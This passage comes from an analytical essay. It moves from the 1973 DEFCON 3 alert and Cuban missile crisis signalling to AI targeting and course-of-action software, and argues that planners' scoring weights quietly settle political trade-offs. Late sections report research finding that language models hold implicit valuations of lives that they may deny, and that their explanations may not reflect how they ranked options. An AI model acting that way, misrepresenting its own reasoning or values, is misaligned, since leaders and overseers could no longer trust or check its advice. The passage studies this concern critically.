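- **11:41 p.m.** Moorer ordered American commands around the world to DEFCON 3.
- **After midnight.** The group learned that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes in Budapest were preparing to fly to Egypt. It alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and sent aircraft carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean.
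- **5:40 a.m., October 25.** The Soviet embassy received a reply in Nixon's name, which Nixon had not seen. It rejected the joint force and warned of "incalculable consequences" if Moscow acted alone.
- **3:40 p.m.** Brezhnev answered. He ignored the dispute over unilateral action and said he had sent 70 observers.

DEFCON 3 put nuclear-armed units at their highest peacetime readiness, one level below DEFCON 2, at which they would have been ready for imminent use. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, was normally at DEFCON 4, while Pacific forces were already at DEFCON 3 because of Vietnam. Commanders canceled leave and called people back to base. The Strategic Air Command spread its refueling planes over more airfields and brought B-52s home from Guam, but it did not put armed bombers in the air.

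Burr concludes that Nixon, overwhelmed by the Watergate scandal, played no part in that evening's discussions. But in a passage of his memoirs quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), Nixon says that he told Haig to plan a firm reaction with Kissinger and that they needed "even the shock of a military alert". Even by this account, he left the others to choose the measures. The vice presidency was vacant, so nobody in the meeting had been elected. According to Moorer's notes, Kissinger said that in Soviet eyes the United States had no functioning president. The group was judging how a foreign government saw American politics, and it responded with a readiness order.

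Kissinger wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert but hoped to avoid a public confrontation, and he asked NATO to keep the measures "totally confidential". But thousands of servicemen could not return to base unnoticed. Dobrynin noted in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* that radio stations, citing Pentagon sources, were reporting the alert before the White House called him. The National Security Archive points out that the Air Force nevertheless deleted the alert from an official history released in 2009.

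The allies were angry because the alert covered American bases in their countries and NATO representatives had heard nothing about it for more than seven hours. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, reported that they felt "irrelevant". Kissinger had expected support from allies who learned of the alert after the fact, but Prime Minister Edward Heath of Britain refused to endorse it.

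### Did the alert work?

Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart, in *The Political Utility of Nuclear Weapons* (1982), judged the alert a success because they thought it showed Moscow that Washington had vital interests at stake and that another step might lead to a war neither side could control. The order of events fits their view, since Brezhnev threatened to act alone, the Americans went on alert, and the Soviet Union did not send troops.

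*We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, drew on interviews with Soviet officials and concluded that Brezhnev had never planned to send troops. Victor Israelyan, a diplomat who was at the Kremlin meetings, recalled that Brezhnev had added the sentence about unilateral steps himself, hoping to make Washington restrain Israel, and that nobody expected a military reaction. When the Politburo discussed the alert on October 25, some members wanted to mobilize troops, but Brezhnev suggested not responding at all. Lebow and Stein therefore thought the alert had prevented nothing and might have provoked a more dangerous reply.

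Lebow and Stein have the better evidence, since Blechman and Hart wrote before Soviet officials could speak freely. Russia Matters summarizes a more recent article that also attributes Soviet behavior to "bad crisis management". But the Soviet officials were recalling events some twenty years later and had reason to make their government look peaceful. We also don't know what Brezhnev would have done if the Third Army had surrendered.

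The letter may not have been the only reason for the alert. Radchenko's New York Times article, *Newly Declassified Documents Show Why the U.S. and the Soviets Came Close*, connects the alert with intelligence about a Soviet ship carrying nuclear cargo. Burr calls the leaked reports about such a ship ambiguous, and that November Kissinger said there was no "confirmed evidence". If the ship did influence the group, Soviet leaders had little chance of inferring that from an alert that came less than two hours after Brezhnev's letter.

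American pressure on Israel probably did more than the alert to end the crisis. On the night of October 26 Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador, "You will not be permitted to destroy the army." Israel agreed the next morning to let supplies through. That was much of what Brezhnev had asked for, and Kissinger could have insisted on it without the alert. According to Dobrynin, Kissinger expressed regret in November and called the alert a rash move.

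### October 1962

In 1973 senior officials chose to send a message, but during the Cuban missile crisis military procedures produced several signals that no civilian had chosen. On October 22, 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval quarantine to stop the Soviet Union from shipping more weapons to Cuba, where it had secretly placed nuclear missiles. Two days later the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2. It kept about an eighth of its B-52 force in the air and dispersed other bombers to civilian airports.

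Washington had approved that alert, but General Thomas Power, the head of the command, then spoke to his commanders over its radio network in plain English, so anyone listening could understand him. He stressed how serious the situation was, said the command was in an advanced state of readiness, and told anyone unsure of their orders to call and check. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, thought Power wanted the Soviets to hear, though the last instruction would also fit a commander trying to prevent a mistake. Nobody in Washington had authorized the broadcast, which came while Kennedy was carefully wording his messages to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

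Meanwhile, the Navy hunted Soviet submarines near the quarantine line, dropping small practice charges to signal them to surface. McNamara approved this procedure and Washington sent Moscow a description, but the submarine captains later said they never received it. Kennedy worried about the hunt and told his advisers he did not want the first Soviet vessel the Americans attacked to be a submarine. On October 27, American ships dropped charges around the submarine B-59, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer aboard recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but that others, including the senior officer Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him. Some fellow officers doubted parts of his account. The danger could arise without the Navy disobeying anyone, because civilians had approved the signal without making sure the submarine crews would understand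 it.

On the same day, an American U-2 plane collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew over Soviet territory. It was a routine scientific flight that nobody had thought to cancel. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters left Alaska to protect it. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The next day, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether the Soviet Union might have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

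### What an alert order sets in motion

Sagan studied three alerts in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985). The earliest came in May 1960, when Defense Secretary Thomas Gates was in Paris for a summit that was collapsing over a U-2 shot down in the Soviet Union. He asked for a quiet check of readiness, but the staff had to choose from the alert levels in its plans, and the Joint Chiefs ordered DEFCON 3. Some bases publicly recalled their personnel, and the press soon had the story.

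In a later book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined what can go wrong once forces are on alert. During the 1973 alert, mechanics at an air base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm while repairing it. Bomber crews ran to their planes and started the engines before an officer recognized the mistake. The crews did what they had trained to do, and the same fault would probably have mattered less at a lower level of readiness.

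Sagan left room for governments to raise alert levels. Dispersing bombers that are parked together on a few airfields can make war less likely, because an enemy might be tempted to strike them first. But he wanted political leaders to learn, before a crisis, what each level would make their forces do. An official who approves DEFCON 3 is in effect approving a whole category of actions, and may never have read the list. Plans written years earlier determine which aircraft move, whose leave ends and what happens at bases in other countries.

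A staff can reasonably answer that the steps depend on one another. Canceling the recall of crews while dispersing the aircraft, for example, could leave planes at distant airfields with nobody to fly them. It is therefore better to separate the steps before a crisis. Planners could prepare one version of an alert that protects forces without drawing much attention, and another that an enemy is meant to notice. They could also list routine activities, such as test launches or flights near a border, that somebody must review when the alert level rises. Kissinger's group had less than two hours between Brezhnev's letter and Moorer's order, and could choose only among existing alerts.

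## What do AI systems do in military planning now?

By late 2026, the AI software with an established record in war mostly found and tracked targets. Programs that write courses of action were mostly prototypes or recent purchases. Software companies promise leaders new options within seconds, or at least overnight, which Kissinger's group lacked in October 1973.

| Job | Examples | State in late 2026 | What a person still decides |
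|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Maven (United States), Gospel and Lavender (Israel) | Used in war | Whether the target is genuine and whether to strike it |
| Matching weapons to targets | Maven's link to Army artillery | In use | Whether to send the fire order |
| Generating and comparing courses of action | Thunderforge, SCEPTER, Agent Network | On trial, under contract or newly launched | The objectives, and which option to adopt |
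| Running war games | Ender's Foundry (United States), an "AI commander" (China) | In development or in the laboratory | The scenario, and what to conclude from the result |

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have algorithms pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir developed from it, combines video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), users can identify a target, weigh possible responses and follow the outcome without changing systems.

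The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps relied on it, and 20 people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Because the corps was not fighting a war in 2022, the comparison is better evidence of what Maven could do in good conditions than of how many people a war would need.

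The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, put Maven's active users at 20,000 in 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said there were about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Not all users choose targets. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its commands in October, also uses it to file routine situation reports.

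In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, an established program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still reported the change as pending. The contract with Palantir has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

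The American war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, was Maven's largest test. Officials say the military used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. During the 78-day Kosovo campaign, the commanding general approved 778 fixed targets. The comparison is rough, because the Iran total may include mobile targets, which the Kosovo figure leaves out.

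Neither official figure shows how much of the work Maven did. American planners had prepared for a war with Iran for years, so analysts may have found many of the first 2,000 targets long before the war began. The officials did not say how many of the software's suggestions people rejected, or how many were wrong. Stanley presented the 13,000 as an achievement in itself, but it is a proxy measure, like the body count in Vietnam.

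Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His statement covers who had the authority, but not how long they looked at each target or whether human approval can keep up at this pace. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's language model Claude, but early in 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

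NATO bought Maven in 2025 for the headquarters from which Clark had directed the Kosovo war, and in June 2026 it declared the system fully ready. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report relaying Reuters, says Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, amid European worries about depending on an American company. The head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it because he did not want a private firm's employees to have access to a national military database. An executive at Palantir, which makes Maven, says that neither the company nor the American government can switch the system off remotely. Even if he is right, a government that checks NATO's targets using only Maven will rely on the same information as the people who proposed them, as NATO's approvers did when they approved the strike that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

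### Israel and Ukraine

Israel uses software to produce lists of targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Aviv Kochavi, a retired officer who was the military's chief of staff until January 2023, said that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war Gospel produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked.

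In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war that began in October 2023. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. They also said they could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in killing a junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

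If the officers were right, people made the most important decisions before any name appeared on a screen. They chose the score at which a man counted as a militant, and one officer said that lowering it added police and civil defense workers to the list. They also set the number of civilians the military would accept killing along with him. These two numbers largely determined how many people could die. A soldier with 20 seconds for each name could refuse a strike, but he could not see or change the policy behind the list.

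Ukraine's Delta system puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map. The defense ministry has said that its image-recognition software spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though the total may include repeat sightings of the same vehicle. Another Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, passes a reported target to guns within range, and officers decide whether to fire.

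### Matching weapons to targets

Maven exchanges data with the system that controls American artillery. It can receive information about available guns and, once a person approves a target, send the order to the battery. The person can stop the order, but bases that decision on information the software has already assembled.

Aircraft are harder to assign. Planners must first decide what an attack should achieve, such as closing a building temporarily, closing it permanently or destroying what is inside. They then need a suitable weapon, a plane that can carry it, a crew qualified to use it, and often tankers and escorts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can choose weapons reliably. They would leave that to experienced people and use software to gather facts that planners may currently have to ask the squadron for, such as whether a particular pilot is qualified to fire a particular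 missile.

The desired effect can be a political choice. If NATO had destroyed Serbia's power plants in 1999 instead of cutting the supply for three nights, the Serbs would have been without electricity long after the war. A planner who tells the software to find the surest way to shut down a power station has already ruled out some outcomes a government might want.

### Generating courses of action

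In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the American company Scale AI a contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. The American commands in the Pacific and Europe were to receive it first. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), an article on Scale AI's website, says that operational plans take two years to write and are often out of date by the time they are printed. It proposes replacing them with plans that are continually revised by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight and test courses of action. This is a seller's description of a future product, and it gives no example of a commander adopting such a plan.

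Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is a larger project with the same commands, plus the one responsible for Latin America. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will recommend courses of action, and that the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting.

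The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". But an agent could leave out a course of action, much as Mullen reportedly held back Cartwright's plan in 2009, and there might be no officer to question about the omission. The department promises rigorous testing, but its announcement includes no test results and describes no use in an operation.

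Southern Command is also due to receive SCEPTER, a program for generating courses of action, with $10 million from a Pentagon fund for projects that are ready for use, according to ExecutiveGov. SCEPTER began at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The software firm Gallatin AI (2026) has taken on supply planning for the Army in Europe and says its program recommends supply and movement plans that human planners can adjust. Scale AI will provide a tool to help people check those plans.

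In November 2025, US Space Command tried out AI tools on its own planning at a four-day meeting (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). More than 70 leaders worked on an order for the coming year's operations. The command gave them five objectives and divided them into four teams, which used three different tools, and staff checked the output. Each team approached the problem differently, and the one that treated Space Command as the force that other forces should support produced the most options for how they could do so.

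That is hardly surprising, and this is the command's account of its own trial. But it shows that a long list of options can still be narrow. People had decided which service the plan should center on before the software wrote anything. A president who saw only the output might notice the number of options and miss that they all shared that starting point.

### War games

The Pentagon's main project in this area is Ender's Foundry, which is meant to build AI-enabled simulations to prepare for enemies that use AI. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026) lists it and a project called Agent Network among seven priority projects the Pentagon unveiled in January, but gives no details of Ender's Foundry beyond its purpose. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the military, has announced a laboratory called GenWar, where players would test plans using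 language models and physics-based simulations.

Chinese researchers have published claims about similar work. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on a paper from China's National Defence University in which an AI program played the supreme commander in large computer war games. The researchers kept the program in the laboratory, and Communist Party doctrine reserves command of the real army for the party. Reuters reported in 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University said its system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which the team said would take human planners 48 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe China as experimenting with tools for strategic and tactical decisions. It is unclear from these reports what Chinese commanders use, and assessing 10,000 scenarios quickly is useful only if the scenarios resemble a war.

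In war games, a person used to play the enemy and could surprise everyone by not acting as the plan required. When a language model plays the enemy, planners also need to know how it behaves under pressure. Researchers have begun to test this.

### From targets to wider decisions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue in a July 2026 study that tools like Maven can do more than targeting. They think such tools help most where many people collect and compare information. Their two detailed examples are artillery resupply, which matters more because faster targeting uses up ammunition sooner, and the air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day's flights.

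In the air tasking cycle, staffs list targets, choose weapons, assign aircraft and write the orders, often copying information between spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose putting the information in one system and automating most of the work of assigning aircraft and writing orders. They say FedEx and Amazon solve a similar problem every day. Software could then rearrange dozens of missions at short notice, which the present process can hardly do. One of them saw how frustrated General Franks was in 2003 when he could not move newly urgent targets into the next day's plan.

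Their case for better records is persuasive. They point out that a planner using an old list might bomb a site that colleagues had since moved to the no-strike list, and a shared list would help prevent that. Their comparison with parcels is weaker. A delivery company's customers tell it where each parcel goes, and it usually delivers them all, but an air commander with too few tankers has to leave some targets for later. Somebody would have to settle disputes like the one between Clark and Short before any scheduling program could begin.

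Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave the first stage of the cycle, in which commanders set objectives, to a later paper on strategic decisions. But one of their examples goes beyond scheduling. They suggest that an AI system could alert a regional commander to unusual enemy behavior, assess the risks and offer ways to "mitigate or deter". Choosing among those options would often be a political decision.

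They warn that staff may stop checking facts they assume the software has checked, that software can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and that leaders may cut the people and time that difficult judgments need. They still recommend trying the new tools in command centers during real operations. Such trials would show how people use the tools under pressure, but would also put untested suggestions in front of commanders who have little time to question them. The systems they propose do not exist yet, and they offer no evidence that savings on the scale of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 would carry over to air planning.

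During the war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, built about 33 tools on Maven in two weeks, according to an official quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). About half were still in use that autumn. One tool picked out and summarized diplomatic cables about bases and overflight rights. The official also said the command used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. The agents could compare runways and fuel, but using another country's airfield might make that country a target or bring down its government.

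Stanley says Maven is also moving into force disposition, or where units are. Another of the Pentagon's seven priority projects, Project Grant, is supposed to replace fixed postures and guesswork in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" based on data. The Potomac Officers Club's short description of the project does not cover who would decide how much pressure to apply, or whether the allies would be told first.

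## Would an AI planner that optimizes means end up setting ends?

An AI planner needs a rule for scoring plans before it can recommend the best one. Plans differ in several ways at once, so the rule has to weigh unlike things against each other, such as enemy launchers destroyed and civilians killed. How many civilian deaths to accept for destroying more launchers is a political choice, because a government would still have to make it even if its staff could forecast every effect perfectly. If political leaders don't set these trade-offs, the developers, the training data or a default setting will.

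This argument applies even if the software has no ambitions and disobeys no one, but it doesn't cover every kind of planning software. A program that only estimates the effects of plans officers have written, and shows them all, doesn't have to make trade-offs. It has to make them once it ranks the plans or leaves some out, and the Pentagon wants Agent Network to recommend courses of action.

### An invented example

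Suppose a government wants to stop a hostile neighbor from firing missiles, and its planning software has produced three plans for attacking the launchers. All the figures here are invented.

| Plan | Launchers destroyed | Own deaths | Civilian deaths | Chance that a third state joins the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5 | 200 | 10% |
| B | 70% | 10 | 40 | 3% |
| C | 50% | 15 | 10 | 1% |

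The software scores each plan like this:

score = percentage of launchers destroyed − own deaths − *w* × civilian deaths − *k* × percentage points of risk that the war widens

The weight *w* sets how much a civilian death counts compared with the death of one of the government's own soldiers, and *k* sets how much a one-point rise in the risk of a wider war counts on the same scale.

| Weights | A | B | C | Winner |
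|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0, *k* = 0 | 85 | 60 | 35 | A |
| *w* = 0.2, *k* = 0 | 45 | 52 | 33 | B |
| *w* = 0.1, *k* = 12 | −55 | 20 | 22 | C |

The forecasts are the same in every row, yet each plan ranks first once. When *k* is zero, B overtakes A once *w* passes about 0.16. At that value, one soldier's death counts the same as about six civilian deaths. McChrystal in effect raised *w* when he limited air strikes on Afghan homes in 2009.

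Setting *k* at 12 makes one percentage point of risk as bad as losing 12 soldiers, so a wider war would count as badly as losing 1,200. That is a low figure for a war with another state. Once it passes 1,250, C wins even if civilian deaths count for nothing. If it passes 3,400, with *w* still at 0.1, even C scores below zero, which is the score for not attacking at all. Software that ranks only these three plans would still put C first, and nobody would learn that the score favored staying home. (The score also ignores what the launchers would do if the government left them alone, which is one more thing somebody chose to leave out.)

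Planners might prefer a limit to a weight. Suppose they keep both weights at zero but tell the software to discard any plan likely to kill more than 50 civilians. The software then discards A and picks B, but gives no weight to the 40 civilian deaths expected under B. With a limit of 250 it would have picked A, and with a limit of 30 only C would have remained. The 2003 threshold sent strikes expected to kill many civilians up to Rumsfeld, whereas this limit removes a plan before anybody sees it. A president might have wanted to see A if the launchers carried nuclear weapons.

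Suppose the software ranks the plans with both weights at zero and shows leaders only the best two, A and B. Leaders whose own weights would be 0.1 and 12 will choose B, although they would have preferred C. This can happen even if every number they see is accurate and they have as long as they like to decide. Mullen reportedly held back Cartwright's plan because he disliked it, but the software can leave out C without anyone having an opinion about it.

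### Who fills in the weights?

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose software that would read a unit's orders, generate possible plans, test them in simulated battles and recommend one. Two of them work for South Korea's defense ministry and its defense research agency. The paper covers only operations and tactics, leaving out strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics. The system would map hospitals and cultural sites, but the paper's named criteria for comparing plans are probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The criteria omit civilian deaths and the danger of a wider war. A developer who built the system from these criteria alone would be setting *w* and *k* to zero, probably without thinking of it as a decision.

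Park and colleagues want the software to explain its recommendation so that a commander can judge whether the plan is the best. But the choice of military objectives can also affect political ends. Park and colleagues write that plans at the operational level should aim at the core of the enemy's forces, such as a high-level command post. A government that wants a negotiated peace may need that command post intact to order its troops to stop, as General Scott needed Mexican officials who could make peace in 1847.

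Users may not be able to fill the gap. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) examines AI advice on whether to go to war, with particular attention to integrators, the people who fit software into an existing organization. It contrasts such advice with encryption, where users know what they want and have failed if the enemy reads their messages and acts on them. Leaders often can't say beforehand what they want from an AI adviser, beyond the right advice, and nobody can find out afterwards what would have happened if they had decided differently. Developers and integrators then have to turn "the right advice" into something a computer can calculate. If they choose badly, the result of the war is unlikely to reveal it.

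Another proposal is to let simulations set the weights. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), whose work the US Defense Department partly funded, note that a simulation can run through far more situations than people could judge one by one. They propose that people design the ethical measures beforehand and choose among a few options at the end. In between, the software would calculate each measure's weight from how much it varies across the simulated situations. If casualties stay high in every scenario, they argue, casualties should get less weight.

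A rule that gives civilian deaths less weight when they are the same under every plan makes some sense if the only task is to choose between plans, since those deaths don't favor any of them. But if every plan would kill 200 civilians, leaders might decide not to attack at all, and the rule would make that reason not to attack harder to see.

Akay and colleagues try three formulas on an invented case in which software ranks two kinds of scenario by how suitable they are for using an autonomous weapon. Force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, averages 15 in the first kind and 8 in the second. Proportionality, which stands for how ethically acceptable an attack would be, averages 4 in the first and 10 in the second.

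| How the formula sets the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the pattern of variation in the simulations | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| From the gap between the simulations and an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| From a comparison of each measure with the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The second scenario ranks first whenever force protection has a weight below about 0.46, so the choice of formula determines the top-ranked scenario. The middle row gives proportionality about 13 times as much weight as force protection, but the expert never judged it to be that much more important. The formula gives more weight to a measure the further the simulations depart from what the expert expected. If the expert had predicted the pattern for proportionality exactly, the formula would have given proportionality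 no weight.

Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgment is important and assume that the commander has approved the measures and their scales in advance. They rely heavily on that assumption, but an officer can approve a sensible scale for proportionality without knowing what the formula will do with it. They add that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire, with or without an expert's estimates.

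### Weights that nobody wrote down

In all these examples, someone can at least look up the weights. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how military decision software has moved from hand-written rules toward patterns learned from data, and adopts a definition of AI as a system that works toward "human-defined objectives". That is only partly true of a language model. Its developers defined a training objective, which was roughly to predict text and then to give answers that scored well in further training. Nobody specified how many civilian deaths are as bad as one lost aircraft. The model's recommendations still imply an answer, but that answer depends on billions of numbers inside the model, none of which is *w*.

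Researchers can estimate such weights from a model's choices, much as economists infer what shoppers value from what they buy. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave an OpenAI model 640 versions of a decision to invade, covering every combination of seven factors in five scenarios, and measured how far each factor moved its answer. Among the costs, heavy civilian deaths moved it least. This does not show how the model weighs one civilian's life against one soldier's, because the high and low figures differed by at least 9,000 deaths for the invader's soldiers and by as little as 5,000 for civilians. Average willingness to invade ranged from about 2 out of 100 in one model to 39 in another. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the spread suggests that a defense ministry could change the advice it gets by changing suppliers.

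Asking a model what it values is unreliable because its answers may not match its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tries to infer a model's values from many choices between outcomes. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that American lives were worth much less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones, although the model might deny any such preference if asked. However, choices between abstract outcomes may not predict how a model ranks military plans. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports large gaps between some models' direct answers and the values estimated from their choices, but the estimates have limited validity because the choices are not fully consistent. If a model has no stable priorities, leaders face a different problem, because the trade-offs in a plan may depend on the wording of the request.

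### Targets per day

A score can also mislead when everyone knows what it is. Suppose a headquarters tells its software to maximize the number of targets struck per day, the kind of figure that officials gave for the war with Iran. The software would rank striking ten empty trucks above striking one well-defended command post. It would score every day of a bombing pause as zero, even if the pause was producing a settlement. It would never recommend ending the war, because no targets would be struck afterward.

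Commanders in Vietnam made a similar mistake with the body count. Software adds to the problem by searching through many more plans. Every score contains errors, and the plan with the highest score is often one that was overrated by chance. Suppose all the candidate plans are equally good and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring of three plans will score about 4 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 will score about 16 points too high.

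Repeating the simulations would average out random errors, but not an error in the score itself, such as a missing term for civilian deaths. A staff that writes three plans may never think of one that scores well but defeats the purpose of the war. Software that tests thousands overnight, as Scale AI proposes, is more likely to find such a plan and rank it first.

### Do people keep the judgment?

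The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay are more optimistic about the human role. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI is not a simple substitute for human decision-making, and that relying on it will make people more important in war. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, and judgment specifies what each outcome is worth. Because decisions need both, judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay call defining the goals and limits of an operation, including its rules of engagement, the "consummate act of judgment", and they think AI is of little help with it.

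Most of this supports the optimization argument. In the invented example, *w* and *k* are what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by judgment, and they agree that the software cannot discover them by predicting better. But their theory implies only that some human makes the judgment, and that human could be a software developer rather than an elected leader or a commander. They acknowledge this when they call it an open question "who makes the motivating judgments and when".

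They expect the answer to vary with the task. If people can specify in advance which action suits which conditions, one judgment can govern many cases, and decisions tend to move toward the top of the organization. If the cases differ too much for that, people lower down have to judge each prediction as it arrives. In their classification, intelligence and planning have plentiful data but require difficult judgment. People can use AI for such work if they put a lot of effort into guiding and checking it.

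Language models that can draft plans blur the line between prediction and judgment. Even if such a model only predicts what a staff officer would write, that writing includes judgments about acceptable losses and risk. The model's recommendation will therefore contain values even when the user supplies none.

Davidovic (2026) goes further in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* and considers a language-model agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector. It might set itself smaller goals, such as watching the area, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, and reorder them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a person. Moving interception ahead of identification would change the balance between firing too soon and waiting too long, which the captain of the Vincennes also had to weigh. Davidovic concludes that such agents are incompatible with human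 judgment when they combine sensor data or manage battles in lethal settings. Her example shows that an agent could make such a choice, but a commander might still forbid interception before identification. She also grants that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using agents this way.

People may also run short of judgment. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats judgment as a resource that fatigue, overload and stress can use up. It advises commanders to consider opaque systems when they would otherwise lack the judgment they need for current and coming tasks. That may be sensible advice for an exhausted officer, but she would hand over more of the analysis in a crisis, when the political trade-offs matter most. Goldfarb and Lindsay can be right that AI increases the demand for judgment and still overestimate how much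 people will exercise. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender name, which left little time for judgment.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared West Point cadets with the public, suggests that military education makes people more likely to use AI advice appropriately, though it could not prove this. But the task was to identify a target, which is a question of fact. An officer who is good at spotting a misidentified truck may still accept a ranking of options that gives no weight to what an ally will think.

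Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, also expects armed forces that adopt AI to standardize their work more so that automated systems can function. Commercial AI works well where there is plenty of data and many chances to learn, and war rarely offers either. If they do standardize, staffs may come to define goals in a form the software can score, such as targets per day, which is much easier to enter than the chance that a peace will last.

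### Human staffs have hidden weights too

McChrystal's troop request for Afghanistan also rested on a political judgment, one that nobody could examine directly. Three RAND researchers, Miller, Kaplan and Edwards, made a general argument of this kind in *JUDGE* (1967), a study of how the Air Force handled urgent requests from ground troops for air support. Each request carried a priority number, but nearly everyone marked theirs "1", so the numbers were useless for ranking requests. Whether the Army or the Air Force made the final decision on a request depended mostly on the personalities involved.

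Their alternative, JUDGE, divided the work between officers and a computer. An officer would put a value on destroying each target as the request came in. The computer would multiply that value by the chance of success, then subtract what the same aircraft might achieve against a more important target later. It would send whatever number of aircraft gave the highest expected gain, which could be none. Miller and colleagues argued that every command system rests on value judgments and that it is better to make them explicit.

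In a war game with experienced officers, JUDGE did better than a simulation of the existing system. But the two were compared on expected value according to the officers' own numbers, which JUDGE was built to maximize. The test shows that a machine can apply officers' values more consistently than officers do, but it cannot show that the values were right. The numbers measured a target's military worth, so harm to a nearby village would have counted only if an officer thought to lower the target's value because of it.

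Plans made without AI can therefore also contain hidden political choices, omit options and use bad proxy measures, but software can make these problems harder to notice. Ten headquarters with separate staffs will make different assumptions, and their disagreements can alert a leader, as the dispute between the two generals in Iraq could in 2006. If they all use the same planner, they share its weights, and a leader may mistake their agreement for confirmation. A company can also change those weights in an update, without any officer giving an order.

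Questioning an AI planner also differs from questioning an officer. When officials asked McChrystal what he meant by "defeat", his answer showed them that the campaign's goal was less settled than his report had suggested. A language model will also answer questions about its recommendation, but its answer may not describe how it ranked the options. Officers give misleading accounts of their reasons too, but doing so can damage their careers and reputations.

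### Can leaders inspect the trade-offs?

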